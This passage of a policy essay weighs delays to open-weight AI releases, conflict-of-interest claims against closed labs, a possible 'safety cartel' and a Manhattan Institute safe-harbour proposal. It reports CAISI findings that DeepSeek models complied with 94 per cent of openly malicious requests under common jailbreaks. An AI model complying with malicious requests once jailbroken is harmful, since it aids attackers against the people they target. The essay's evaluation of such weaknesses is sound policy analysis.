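Both points can be true, because defenders differ. Hugging Face had engineers who could use an open model during an attack. A hospital mostly waits for updates from software companies, so it gains from a delay in which others find and fix the flaws. The closed developers could also reduce the harm from the delay by giving more defenders access to their models. In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers offer special access to people who study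 defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. While this is the case, a delay also holds up legitimate research.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Hall that he doubted whether restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere. The November rankings of general ability support him, since the leading open model was Chinese. His argument is weaker if one developer is well ahead in a dangerous skill, as Zhipu was in August. Stoica also objected to a few companies controlling the most powerful systems, and a longer delay makes that problem worse.

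The companies that warn about open weights often compete with the developers who release them. In July, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning American policymakers about powerful Chinese open models. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, called the timing of calls for a slower pace "very suspicious" in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. She thought the companies were worried about both safety and their business. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, warned against letting companies "basically form a safety cartel".

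His warning applies directly to the agreements that would gain the most time. A promise among a few leading companies not to publish a product, on condition that all their rivals do the same, would look much like a cartel to a competition authority. If the danger is real, the agreement benefits the public, but it also benefits the companies by keeping a free alternative off the market. Independent measurements help to separate the public benefit from the companies' interest. CAISI and AISI both found worrying cyber skills in open models. They sell no models, so they have no commercial reason to exaggerate, although a government may have political reasons.

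American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting it only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The institute argues that developers build on Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American ones.

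The proposal's view of what makes an open model safer is sensible. It cites CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests under common jailbreaks, compared with 8 per cent for the American models in the comparison. It also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model tested, so openness alone doesn't explain the difference. A customer who wants to run a model on its own servers would be better off with one that has passed an independent test.

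Attackers, however, would look for the most capable model without working safeguards, and scheduled American releases wouldn't make that model unavailable. The bargain could make publishing such a model less profitable, because fewer honest customers would need it. But it offers Moonshot AI and Xiaomi nothing in return for holding back, so they could still decide when a dangerous capability becomes public.
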